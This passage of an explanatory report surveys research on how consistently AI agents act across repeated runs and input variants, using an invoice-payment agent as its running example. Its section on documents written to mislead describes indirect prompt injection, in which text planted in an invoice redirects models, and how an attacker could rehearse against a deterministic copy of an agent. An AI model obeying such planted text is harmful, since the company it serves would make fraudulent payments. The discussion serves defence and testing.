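The agents in Khatchadourian's experiments worked on two sets of 50 invented financial cases. In one, they investigated alerts about suspicious transactions and chose whether to escalate the alert, dismiss it or investigate further. They could check a sanctions list, look up the customer and calculate a risk score. In the other, they dealt with data errors and chose whether to repair the record, escalate it or quarantine it. The study covers 2,957 runs in 12 combinations of model and task. The table shows the percentage of cases on which all runs agreed, and leaves out one combination in which the model never used a tool.

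| Model | Runs per case | Alerts: decision | Alerts: tool order | Data errors: decision | Data errors: tool order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86 | 92 | 84 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68 | 66 | 94 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82 | 44 | 84 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72 | 44 | 64 | 20 |

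Claude Sonnet 4 has the widest gap between consistency in its decisions and consistency in its tool calls. On the data errors, its three runs reached the same decision in 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. A different order may be harmless if the agent ends up with the same information. That could explain the gap on the alerts, where Sonnet called the same set of tools in every run of every case. In 44% of the data-error cases, however, at least one run used a tool that another did not.

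Repeatability also depended on the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the same decision in every run on 68% of the alerts and 94% of the data errors. A model that repeats its decisions in someone else's test may therefore not repeat them on a company's invoices.

The small models, which ran on local machines, appear more repeatable in the table than the hosted ones, but the settings differed. Khatchadourian asked for a temperature of zero and a fixed seed on the local machines, while the Claude models ran at Anthropic's default temperature. The small models also had more chances to disagree, with eight runs instead of three. Using only three of the eight local runs would make the counts equal, but the settings would still differ. The decision figures may also be too high for any of the models, because the test software filled in a default when it found no valid decision.

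### Fifteen models on customer service and research

Rabanser and colleagues tested more recent models, 15 in all, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*. The other 24 were left out because another team had found errors in them. Each agent did every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. The reasoning models ran at their default settings, so random sampling may account for some of their variation.

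In June 2026, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* listed outcome consistency scores between 0.31 and 0.77 for 13 agents. Each score is a multiple of 1/26, rounded. This fits an early version of the formula, since corrected, that mistakenly gave zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed. The scores are thus the share of the 26 tasks on which an agent succeeded all five times or failed all five times, ranging from 8 tasks to 20.

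The lowest-scoring agent succeeded in 65% of its runs, but it succeeded all five times on at most 8 of the 26 tasks (31%). The highest-scoring agent succeeded in 83% of its runs, and all five times on at most 20 tasks (77%). Someone who saw only the success rates would overestimate how often a customer could rely on either agent.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* uses the corrected formula and covers both sets of tasks. Its outcome consistency scores for 15 agents range from 0.55 to 0.87. The four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores. The least accurate agent, which succeeded 17% of the time, has the fifth-highest score, 0.80, because it failed repeatedly on the same tasks.

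The agents chose similar kinds of actions in each run but often in a different order. The average similarity between runs was 0.77–0.90 when order didn't count and 0.58–0.78 when it did. Their computing use also varied a lot, particularly on GAIA, which makes costs harder to budget.

Many agents had more trouble when their instructions were reworded without a change in meaning than when their tools had faults. After the rewording, they kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy.

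When the researchers asked agents to rate their own confidence, recent models gave ratings that were closer on average to their real success rates. The ratings were less useful for telling successes from failures. When a success and a failure were picked at random, the success had the higher confidence rating between 54% and 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Some small models could also be consistent because they fail every time, as the least accurate agent on the tracker mostly did.

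All these comparisons require repeated runs. Mehta simulated running each question only once and found that 29% of such tests would put the four models in the wrong order of accuracy. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that it takes about nine runs per task to detect an improvement of two percentage points on their 500 coding tasks. Detecting one point takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

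### When agreement goes with being right

Agreement between runs is often associated with success. The next table groups Mehta's questions by the number of different sequences the ten runs produced and shows the percentage of correct answers in each group.

| Model | All questions | One or two sequences | Four or more sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% |
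| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% |

Much of the gap comes from the difficulty of the questions, since hard ones produce both more variation and more mistakes. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link between variation and mistakes disappeared for Claude and became much weaker for GPT-5 and Llama, but it remained fairly strong for Gemini.

A similar pattern appeared when Mehta gave the same models 50 software-repair tasks, five times each. The number of steps varied least for Claude, by 18% of its average, followed by GPT-5 at 30%, Gemini at 47% and Llama at 69%. Success rates are available for three of the models on ten of these tasks. Claude solved 58%, GPT-5 32% and Llama 4%, so the more consistent models were also more accurate. But this compares only three models on ten tasks, and it doesn't show that making a model more consistent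 would make it more accurate.

On the hardest questions, agents that acted consistently were mostly repeating a mistake. Mehta found 61 combinations of model and hard question in which the agent took only one or two different sequences of actions across runs. In 52 of them, the most common answer was marked wrong. About 30% of those 52 answers were correct but worded differently, such as "Kelly Osbourne" for "Kelly Lee Osbourne", and the rest were errors.

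*SWE-NFI* (2026) tested agents on improving software without changing what it does. One agent, built on GPT-4.1, was perfectly consistent only because its overall score was 0.0 in all five runs.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that, among models with similar benchmark results, the more consistent ones were more prone to mistakes on a medical test. It measured how consistently models applied a concept across related prompts, which is a little different from repeating one prompt. However, a given model was no more likely to make mistakes on the concepts it applied most consistently.

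Running an agent again won't reveal a systematic error, such as always leaving out the delivery charge, and a company can't guard against the error until somebody notices it. In Mehta's test, 61% of the questions that Claude got wrong had only one or two sequences, compared with 25% for Llama. Claude was steadier and made fewer errors, but rerunning it would have exposed a smaller share of them.

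### When varied attempts help

For some jobs, people want variety. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a brainstorming tool would be bad if it returned the same ideas each time, and they advise users to leave out measures that don't suit their purpose. Variety can also help an agent find a correct answer. When Mehta's agents took four or more routes through a hard question, at least one of the ten runs was right 39% of the time.

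Running a task several times helps only if someone can pick out the correct run, as programmers can by testing the code. An accounts department could run the invoice agent several times without letting it pay, but couldn't tell from the results which run was correct.

The obvious solution is a vote. Suppose an agent handles one invoice correctly in 60% of runs and makes the same mistake in the others. The majority of three independent runs will be right with probability

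$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

A majority vote selects the more common answer more often than a single run does, so it increases errors when an agent is usually wrong. If the agent is right in only 40% of runs, the majority of three independent runs will be wrong 64.8% of the time, up from 60% for a single run.

In Mehta's test, voting across three runs raised accuracy by two percentage points for Llama and by less than one for the other models. Voting across ten runs raised Llama's accuracy by only 4.4 points and slightly lowered Gemini's. Earlier work on single answers, without tools, had found gains of 5 to 17 points. Mehta attributes the difference to early mistakes that commit an agent to the wrong path in run after run.

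Disagreement between runs was more useful as a reason not to answer. When Mehta kept only the questions on which three runs agreed, accuracy rose to 87–88% for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but 38–46% of the questions went unanswered. Gemini's accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest a compromise that they call speculative. An agent could try different strategies during development and then follow one consistent plan in use. This seems right for paying invoices, since a company gains little from an agent that changes how it pays them from one run to the next.

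### Whether better models will end the problem

If models become accurate enough, measuring their consistency separately may become unnecessary, because an agent that is always right is also always consistent. If an agent succeeds in 99% of its runs, five runs will all succeed at least 95% of the time, however the failures are distributed. If it succeeds in only 80%, five runs might never all succeed.

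Rabanser and colleagues reply that agents are still far from that limit on realistic tasks, and that harder tests will replace the ones agents master. In the blog post, they say that for unsupervised high-stakes work, reliability stops being a separate concern only when accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. For a company that pays 10,000 invoices a month, 99% accuracy means 100 mistakes a month, 99.9% means 10 a month, and 99.999% means about one every ten months.

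The researchers don't think agents based on language models are on course to reach that threshold, but they admit they could be wrong. If the agents' reliability scores kept rising in a straight line, they would reach 100% in about three years. The researchers expect slower progress because they assume that going from 99% to 99.9% is about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

Their own measurements can't settle the matter because they don't cover newer models. On 25 November 2026, the tracker still listed the same 15 agents, none of which used GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4. Of the models it had added most recently, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

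*ChiProgramBench* (2026) provides some data on newer models. Agents experiment with the pins of an unknown chip and try to rebuild its circuit. In two identical trials of each of 18 tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed both times on five tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on six. The share of the chip's function that the agent reproduced differed by an average of 15 to 16 percentage points between the two trials of a task. Guidance about the chip's function cut this gap to 11 points for GPT-6 Astra and 7 for Opus 5.5, but widened it for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

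Current models can still vary a great deal between runs when a task is near the limit of their abilities. Checking an invoice against a purchase order is much easier, and the best models may do it almost perfectly when the rules are clear. When the rules are unclear, as with the €4,800 invoice, greater accuracy alone can't make the runs agree, because the policy doesn't determine a right answer. A better model might detect the gap and hold the invoice every time. It might also produce a good argument for paying in one run and an equally good one for holding in the next.

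## Documents that mean the same but look different

A deterministic model is guaranteed to give the same output only for the same input, and two copies of an invoice are often different inputs. If a clerk scans the page again, a crease may add a stray character to the text. The supplier's new software may list the items in another order, or a colleague may forward the invoice with a differently worded email. In each case the model receives different tokens and computes different logits, so it may act differently. If it does, a deterministic server will repeat the new action every time it receives that version.

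### Which inputs are equivalent

Two inputs are equivalent if the agent should take the same action on both. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, applies this idea to task descriptions. It pairs descriptions that should lead to the same final state of the system, regardless of the steps in between.

The word "should" makes equivalence a question of policy, so measuring how similar two documents look cannot settle it. Invoices for €4,725 and €4,726 are almost identical, but only the first is within the ceiling. The table shows some changes to the €4,510 invoice, which the agent should pay.

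| Change to the invoice | Correct action |
|---|---|
| The total moves from the bottom of the page to the top | Pay €4,510 |
| The items appear in a different order | Pay €4,510 |
| "3 March 2026" becomes "2026-03-03" | Pay €4,510 |
| A clerk scans the page again | Pay €4,510 |
| One digit of the price and total changes, making €4,610 | Pay €4,610 |
| One digit of the price and total changes, making €4,910 | Hold |
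| One digit of the supplier's bank account changes | Hold |

The date "03/04/2026" means 3 April in most of Europe and 4 March in the United States, so rewriting it is harmless only if the company knows which date the supplier meant.

Whoever is responsible for the payment policy has to decide doubtful cases, such as whether a "handling" charge is the same as a "delivery" charge. People won't always agree. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three people judged whether 328 reworded instructions, including one that replaced "fork" with "tine", still described the same task. At least two of them accepted 98.8% of the rewordings, but all three accepted only 88.1%.

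Software that produces variants also makes mistakes. *perturber* (2026) offers testers 68 changes meant to preserve meaning, and its developers found two defects when they measured whether the changes did so.

### Metamorphic testing

A company can test an agent with equivalent inputs even if nobody knows the right action. The method, metamorphic testing, checks how a program's outputs relate to one another instead of comparing each with a known answer. For the invoice agent, it has four steps:

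1. Choose an original document, such as the €4,800 invoice.
2. Make variants with a known relation to it, for example by reversing the order of the items.
3. Run the agent on the original and on each variant, using a test copy of the accounts that resets after every run.
4. Compare the actions and flag every pair that breaks the expected relation.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) writes such a relation as $\mathcal{R}_i \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o$. If the inputs satisfy the relation $\mathcal{R}_i$, the outputs must satisfy $\mathcal{R}_o$. Let $f(x)$ be the agent's action on invoice *x*. If *x′* differs from *x* only in layout, the test requires

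$$f(x') = f(x)$$

If *x′* instead has a price €50 higher, and the agent should pay both invoices, it requires

$$\text{amount}(f(x')) = \text{amount}(f(x)) + 50$$

A good test includes changes that should alter the agent's action, because an agent that holds every invoice would pass all the layout tests. Testing two layouts of the €4,800 invoice can reveal an agent that pays one and holds the other, but it can't show whether paying or holding is right.

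Random variation complicates the comparison. If an agent pays with probability *p* on the original and *q* on the variant, one run of each will disagree with probability

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

An agent that pays 90% of the time on both layouts will appear to fail the test in 18% of pairs, even though the layout has no effect on it. If the new layout lowers the rate to 60%, the figure rises to 42%. To tell these cases apart, the company needs to know how often the agent's decision changes between runs on the same document. On a deterministic server, one run of each version is enough.

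*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reviews 1,024 papers and collects 191 such relations for language tasks. The researchers implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three older models, with mixed results. They warn that the cause of a failed test may lie in the model's billions of learned numbers, rather than in a faulty line of code, as is often the case in ordinary software.

Nor can a company test every variant. An invoice table with ten rows and five columns can appear in about 435 million different orders.

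### Wording, order and language

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on four office tasks: summarising support cases, summarising chats, answering questions from documents, and extracting details into fixed fields. They built the tasks from 420 invented IT problems and changed one thing at a time.

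GPT-4.1, one of the 11 models tested, judged whether each change altered the content of the answer and, for most tasks, whether it also altered the quality. If half the answers changed in content and 30% of those also changed in quality, the score was 100 − 15 = 85. An improvement counted the same as a decline, so the score measures stability more than accuracy.

The researchers also sent each model the same request twice. The average score was 94.3, even though they had set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed where they could. The table shows how much further the score fell with each kind of change.

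| What changed | Average fall, 11 models | Fall for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling, punctuation, spacing, wording or tone | 8.8 | 2.6 |
| Requested output format, such as JSON or XML | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| Languages of the material and the answer, with English instructions | 12.3 | 2.7 |
| Language of the whole task | 15.1 | 4.2 |
| Order of the parts of the request | 18.0 | 2.1 |

GPT-5.2 was the steadiest model overall, so the averages mostly reflect the weaker models. Size alone didn't explain the differences. Ministral 3 8B scored 89.4 overall, while GPT-OSS 120B, which is about 15 times larger, scored 87.3. But Ministral's score fell to 58 when the answer had to be in YAML, a common data format. A company that needs a particular format should test models in that format.

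These results may not carry over to payments, because none of the tasks involved an action. Nobody checked the machine translations of the case material, so some of the apparent sensitivity to language could come from translation errors.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work, including Sclar and colleagues (2024), showing that trivial changes of format could move a model's test score by several points. To test the common assumption that larger models would overcome this, Romanou and colleagues altered six sets of multiple-choice questions and gave them to models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six sets.

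| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, extra spaces, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Added text, such as an emotional phrase or a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Special characters before or after the question | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 |

In a sample check, 99.8% of the altered questions still contained all the crucial information. However, each model answered each version only once, so random variation may account for part of the losses. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and both models now have successors. Rewording seems to affect agents more than data format does, since most of the agents Rabanser and colleagues tested performed well with reordered fields and different date formats.

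Tables pose a separate problem because their rows and columns usually have no natural order, but a model has to read them in one. In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) shuffled tables and asked questions whose answers didn't depend on the order. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-14B, the strongest open model tested, scored 0.47 out of 1 with the original tables and 0.33 after one random shuffle. Column order generally mattered more than row order. This may be because the model receives a table row by row, so moving a row keeps its contents together, while moving a column rearranges every row.

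### Scanning errors

Many companies use optical character recognition (OCR) to turn paper invoices into text. Contracts often go through OCR too, because people print a digital contract, sign it and scan it back in.

*From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, 2026) measured how OCR affects what a model extracts from a document. It tested five small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, that always chose the most probable token. Each model had to find the company, address, date and total on 347 receipts. With clean text, Qwen2.5-7B found 99.5% of the fields and copied 69% of the values exactly. With text from PaddleOCR, the most accurate of three OCR programs, it found 99.4% of the fields but copied only 57% of the values exactly.

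A harness that checks only whether every field is present would miss almost all of this loss. On one receipt, PaddleOCR turned the date "7/6/2016" into "7/0z018", which is obviously wrong. Qwen then converted that to "7/02/2018", which looks like a valid date. On another receipt, one misplaced price caused the model to attach the wrong prices to three items.

The choice of OCR program mattered even more for forms, where the position of the text on the page shows which label belongs to which value. Qwen copied 50% of values exactly from clean text, 25% from PaddleOCR's text, 11% from Tesseract's and 6% from EasyOCR's. A company that replaces its scanning software may therefore change its agent's decisions even if the model stays the same. Many newer models can read the image directly, which removes the separate OCR step but makes it harder to tell whether an error came from reading the page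 or from interpreting it.

### Documents written to mislead

Some senders want the agent to act wrongly. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection, in which instructions in outside content influence an agent even though their source has no authority to direct it. For example, a supplier can state a price on an invoice but has no authority to set the company's payment rules. The model receives the invoice and the company's instructions as one stream of tokens and may fail to tell them apart.

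In *Render Before Reading* (2026), text added to an ordinary-looking invoice redirected several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7. Looking for suspicious wording won't always help. The test messages in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), some about invoices and payments, are also meant to fool careful human readers. A digital signature on the payment order doesn't solve the problem either, because it protects the execution of the order but not the reasoning that produced it (*Whispers of Wealth*, 2026).

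Determinism helps an attacker who has an exact copy of the agent. The attacker could try different texts in private until one worked, and could then be sure that it would work on the real agent and keep working as long as the data and configuration stayed the same.

Dong and colleagues' shuffled tables give some idea of how much an attacker gains from rehearsal. One random shuffle lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score from 0.47 to 0.33. Using the most harmful of 20 shuffles for each question lowered it to 0.30, and a search that used the model's internal calculations lowered it to 0.26. The single random shuffle caused most of the drop, but the pattern may differ for planted instructions, because an attacker can choose their words as well as the order.

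Randomness is a poor defence, though. Suppose an agent pays a fraudulent invoice in 10% of runs, and the company has no check for duplicates. An attacker who sends the invoice ten times has a 65% chance of being paid at least once. A deterministic agent that withholds payment the first time will do the same for every exact copy, although the attacker can still alter the text and try again.

Determinism also makes failures easier to fix. If a planted text succeeds in only 10% of runs, an ineffective change to the instructions will still pass five test runs in a row 59% of the time. On a deterministic server, the company can reproduce the failure exactly and needs only one run to check whether a change stops it.

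Determinism probably helps the company more than the attacker, as long as outsiders can't get the agent's instructions and configuration. A fix for one text may still fail against a slightly different one, so the company should also test variants of the attack.

### Converting documents to a fixed structure

The most direct remedy is to turn every invoice into the same kind of record before the agent decides anything. A converter could write all amounts in cents, put the year first in every date and sort the items by product code. If *c* is the converter and *f* is a deterministic agent whose other inputs stay the same, then

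$$c(x) = c(x') \;\Rightarrow\; f(c(x)) = f(c(x'))$$

Two layouts that produce the same record will therefore always lead to the same action. The company should check that the model handles the chosen order well, but that order doesn't have to be the one the model handles best.

This moves the problem to the converter, which can also be fragile. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Document Parsers Break?*, added small marks to pages before two programs converted them into structured text. Marks covering about 0.1% of a page, placed where they disrupted its structure, lowered the share of questions answered correctly from the converted text by 5.5 to 7.3 percentage points. Erasing the same area elsewhere lowered it by at most 0.5 points. A thin line through one row of an invoice could therefore do more harm than a larger stain in the margin.

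Specialised OCR programs may be the better choice for a company that wants predictable errors. *FinCriticalED* (2025), a test on financial documents, found that these programs tended to repeat the same mistakes, while general models that read images made more varied ones. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) recommends measuring accuracy separately for scanned and digital documents, for different languages and currencies, and for layouts from new suppliers. Suppliers can avoid scanning by sending invoices as structured data.

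A fixed record also keeps much of a document's free text away from the model that decides, so planted instructions are less likely to reach it. But the record may leave out something useful, such as a note that the buyer agreed to pay for delivery. If the converter is a language model, planted text could still mislead it.

### Training and clearer policies

Developers can also train models to ignore differences in appearance. *Beyond Human Annotation* (2026) describes training on documents with shuffled blocks of text and altered spacing. *Towards Platonic Representation for Table Reasoning* (2026) reports that broadly similar training raised one model's score for robustness to column reordering from 0.22 to 0.61. However, that score was for the lists of numbers a search system uses to represent tables, not for decisions.

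A model can even be designed to ignore order. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examined Mitra, a specialised model that predicts labels from tables of data and treats rows and columns as unordered sets. After random shuffles, at least 99.5% of its predicted labels stayed the same, and the study attributes the remaining differences to rounding. However, Mitra can't read an invoice or call a payment tool, and a company that rents a general model can't redesign it.

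The company can more easily clarify its policy. A rule on delivery charges makes a random draw less likely to reverse the decision on the €4,800 invoice, and it should also make a change of layout less likely to reverse it. The rule also helps testers decide which documents are equivalent.

But the policy is also part of the model's input, and its wording can matter. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that converts written data-access policies into formal rules. Its accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points when the researchers reworded the policies, but they tested only 38 sentences, so the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 20 points. A company should therefore keep the wording of its payment rules fixed and repeat its tests whenever it edits them. For a rule as simple as a 5% ceiling, it can also do the calculation in ordinary code so that the model doesn't have to interpret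 the rule.

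## Moving decisions into fixed workflows and program code

Besides applying the 5% ceiling, ordinary code can look up the purchase order, set the sequence of steps and decide whether to pay the invoice. Each choice moved from the model to code removes one chance for two runs to differ. If a model makes ten independent choices per invoice, and each comes out the usual way 98% of the time, all ten do so in 82% of runs. With two choices left to the model, the figure is 96%.

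### Required output formats

The loosest restriction fixes only the form of the model's requests. Sureshkumar (2026), in *R-LAM*, describes a harness for scientific data analysis in which every action has to be a record with seven parts:

$$a = \langle \text{id}, \text{type}, \text{inputs}, \text{parameters}, \text{preconditions}, \text{effects}, \text{metadata} \rangle$$

For an invoice payment, the type would be "pay", the inputs would be the invoice and its purchase order, and the parameters would be the supplier's account, the amount and the date. The precondition is that the invoice is unpaid, and the effect is that it becomes paid. The metadata holds details such as the time and the model's settings. The harness checks each record before running anything, and rejects any record that lacks a field or has a false precondition.

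A format like this stops the agent from paying "about €4,500" or calling a tool that doesn't exist. The agent can still pay €5,410 for the €4,510 invoice, because €5,410 is a valid amount. The format also doesn't determine whether to pay the €4,800 invoice, and neither would any other schema.

### One permitted tool at a time

A finite-state harness also fixes the order of the steps. It divides the task into named states, lists the permitted moves between them, and allows one tool in each. The invoice agent might have these five:

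| State | Permitted tool | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Extract fields | Every required field has a value |
| Find the order | Look up order | Exactly one order matches |
| Decide | Record decision | The decision is "pay" or "hold" |
| Pay | Send payment | The bank confirms |
| Hold | Add to review queue | The queue confirms |

In the earlier example of five runs on one invoice, a fixed workflow would have removed the two harmless differences, a swapped order of lookups and one extra lookup. The overpayment would still have gone through. To prevent it, the harness would have to copy the amount from the invoice record instead of letting the model type it.

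*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested a harness that checks the shape and type of each tool's output, retries a failed step a limited number of times, and then stops the run. The harness also forces the model to call the permitted tool, using a setting that some of the newest models reject. When a step has only one possible tool and the arguments are already known, the harness could run the tool without calling the model.

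### What Dhage's harness changed

Dhage used two invented tasks with known answers. In one, the agent calculated the expected credit loss on 12 loans, the amount a lender should expect to lose to borrowers who don't repay. Four of the loans were deliberately invalid. In the other, the agent classified ten contract clauses by keyword, with a fixed order of priority. Both tasks had the same four steps: load the data, validate it, calculate or classify, and write a report.

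Two public models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, did each task 100 times under each of three conditions. The table shows the share of runs whose complete trace, including the plan the model wrote before it started, exactly matched the most common trace.

| Task | Model | No harness | Fixed states | Fixed states and checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit loss | Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contract clauses | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
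| Credit loss | Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contract clauses | Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The harness with fixed states is meant to make runs alike, but it improved exact repetition in one of the four combinations, worsened it in two and made no significant difference in the fourth. Dhage looked at each layer of the traces separately and found that in successful runs the tools, states and final outputs were almost identical with or without the harness, but the plans varied. One run might write "load_document" and another "Load Document", and either spelling could be the more common one in a batch of 100.

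If this explanation is right, the harness did not change how consistently the agent repeated its actions, and the scores changed because the wording of the plans changed. Dhage's significance tests seem to contradict this, with p-values of 0.006 for the improvement and 0.038 and below 0.001 for the two declines. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the harness had no effect. But an ordinary comparison of two percentages gives p-values of about 0.07, 0.08 and 0.01, in the same order, so two of the three changes could easily be due to chance.

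### Checking the plan before any tool runs

In the third condition, the model had to write its plan as a list of states, with the intended tool for each. The harness compared the list with the permitted sequence and ran no tools until they matched. After a mismatch, the harness had the model write a new plan, by default up to twice, and stopped the run if none matched.

Three of the four combinations then scored 1.000. Qwen scored 0.980 on the credit-loss task because it failed to call a required tool in two runs, even after the retries. The paper's abstract gives a score of 1.000 for all four combinations, which contradicts the paper's results.

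These scores also overstate the improvement. When Dhage added the check, he also made the software log a standardised version of each accepted plan instead of the model's own wording. Both tasks have only one permitted sequence, so every accepted plan produces the same log entry. Part of the rise from 0.38 to 1.00 therefore comes from a change in the measurement, and Dhage acknowledges that the change removes differences in wording "mechanically". A fairer test would standardise the plans in all three conditions before comparing them. Since the tools and outputs already matched in nearly every successful run, the remaining gain would probably be small. The share of runs with the right answer was already between 97% and 100%, so it also had little room to improve.

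When each state permits only one tool, the plan can't change the sequence of actions. Checking the plan makes more sense when the agent can choose between several actions, such as searching the company's email, looking up the supplier or converting a currency. A company could then accept any plan in which the agent looks up the purchase order before paying and pays no more than once.

The next table compares the version with checked plans to the other two by number of tokens and median time per run.

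| Task | Model | Tokens, against no harness | Time, against no harness | Tokens, against fixed states | Time, against fixed states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit loss | Qwen | −15% | −14% | +2% | −12% |
| Contract clauses | Qwen | −17% | −25% | +3% | −21% |
| Credit loss | Gemma | −16% | +47% | +5% | +24% |
| Contract clauses | Gemma | −17% | +41% | +4% | +15% |

Dhage suggests that Gemma was slower because it had to rewrite more of its plans, but didn't count the rewrites. Gemma's plans added only slightly more tokens than Qwen's, which gives this explanation little support. The runs went through a service that passes requests on to other companies' servers, and its speed may have changed during the study. Gemma's extra time over fixed states rose from 14% after the first 50 runs to 24% after 100 on the credit-loss task, and from 5% to 15% on the contract task. Dhage takes the increase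 as a sign that the effect is real, but busier servers during the later runs could also explain it.

Dhage points out that neither task required judgement or had more than one correct route. Even 100 identical runs do not rule out an agent that deviates up to 3% of the time.

### When a script does as well

R-LAM, whose action format appeared above, leaves the model more freedom than Dhage's harness. The model proposes one action at a time, and R-LAM's harness validates it, runs it and records the result. Sureshkumar tested R-LAM on a five-step analysis of a well-known breast cancer dataset: loading the data, computing statistics, rescaling the numbers, training a classifier and measuring its accuracy. An agent without these restrictions and an ordinary script with no model ran the same analysis.

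The script, R-LAM and the unrestricted agent all reached an accuracy of 0.9877. Sureshkumar rates the script and R-LAM as having no variance between runs and the unrestricted agent as variable, even though that agent also chose the right five steps. The rating is a simple yes or no, based on only 5 to 10 runs.

The script's result is more useful to a company deciding what to build, because if the steps never change, a script is as repeatable as a restricted agent and doesn't require paying for a model. R-LAM's advantages over the script were its complete record and its ability to adapt. When Sureshkumar made the training step fail on purpose, R-LAM kept the failed action in the record and linked the recovery step to it. An invoice agent would need to adapt if, for example, a supplier left out the order number and the agent had to find the order some other way.

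### Writing the invoice rule as a program

For the decision itself, a company can ask a model to write a program once and then use that program for every invoice. The following version works in whole cents, which avoids rounding:

```
def decide(invoice, order):
    if invoice.account != order.account:
        return "hold"
    if invoice.currency != order.currency:
        return "hold"
    amount = invoice.total
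    if 100 * amount <= 105 * order.total:
        return "pay"
    return "hold"
```

For the €4,510 invoice, the program compares 45,100,000 with 47,250,000 and pays. For the €4,800 invoice, it compares 48,000,000 with 47,250,000 and holds.

The second result depends on the line that sets the amount. As written, delivery counts towards the ceiling. The other reading of the policy would need a different line:

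```
    amount = invoice.total - invoice.delivery
```

The €4,800 invoice then comes to 47,000,000, and the program pays it. Whoever writes this line has to choose one reading or the other. The finance director could also ask for a program that calculates both amounts and holds the invoice when they lead to different actions. That is also a policy decision, and a sensible one until the company has agreed on a rule.

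If a model writes the program, it may make the choice without any note of it in the output, and it may choose differently if someone requests the same program next month. The company should therefore save the program instead of regenerating it, and whoever is responsible for the payment policy should read the line about the amount. Reading that line is much easier than finding the same choice in the reasoning of a thousand separate runs.

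Writing the rule down also exposes gaps unrelated to delivery. The program above checks each invoice separately. If a supplier sends two invoices of €4,600 against the same €4,500 order, both pass, and the company pays €9,200. To prevent this, the program needs a record of how much the company has already paid against the order.

The choice of rule also affects how much work is left for the model. If delivery counts, the program needs only the invoice total. If it doesn't, the model has to recognise the delivery charge, which one supplier may call "carriage" and another may combine with packaging. A company with no strong view on delivery might prefer to count it for this reason alone.

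### A vendor's case for generated code

Campfire, a company that sells AI accounting software, makes the commercial argument for this approach in an October 2026 Observer article. It stopped asking its model to do the accounting directly and increasingly has it write code, in Python or the database language SQL, that applies fixed rules to the data. Campfire gives the example of a company that records the same kind of Uber transaction 500 times and wants the same category every time. A correct program would make no mistakes, while a model that is right 99.9% of the time, independently on each transaction, would have a 39% chance of making at least one.

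Campfire also reports that some newer models did worse than their predecessors on its customers' work, and in one case it went back to an older model. A saved program avoids this problem because it gives the same results even after the company changes models or the provider retires the one that wrote it. The article does not measure how much more repeatable the accounting became, and Campfire has a product to sell. But its central claim, that ordinary code gives the same result from the same data, needs little evidence.

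Campfire acknowledges that generated code can contain errors and that the rules or the data may be wrong. A faulty program will repeat its mistake on all 500 transactions, though systematic errors like this are easier to catch than random ones.

Code is easier to check when the reviewer knows the rule it should follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known logic bugs, meaning places where a program breaks a rule it should obey. Its review found 11 bugs when it had only the source code and 20 when Anthropic also told it the rule. When the model instead tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct, being told the rule raised the number found from 8 to 21. The test counted a bug as found if any of three attempts found it, so a single review would probably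 find fewer. The bugs were in database, compression and image software, but a written rule on delivery should help a reviewer of payment code in the same way.

### Reading the document still takes a model

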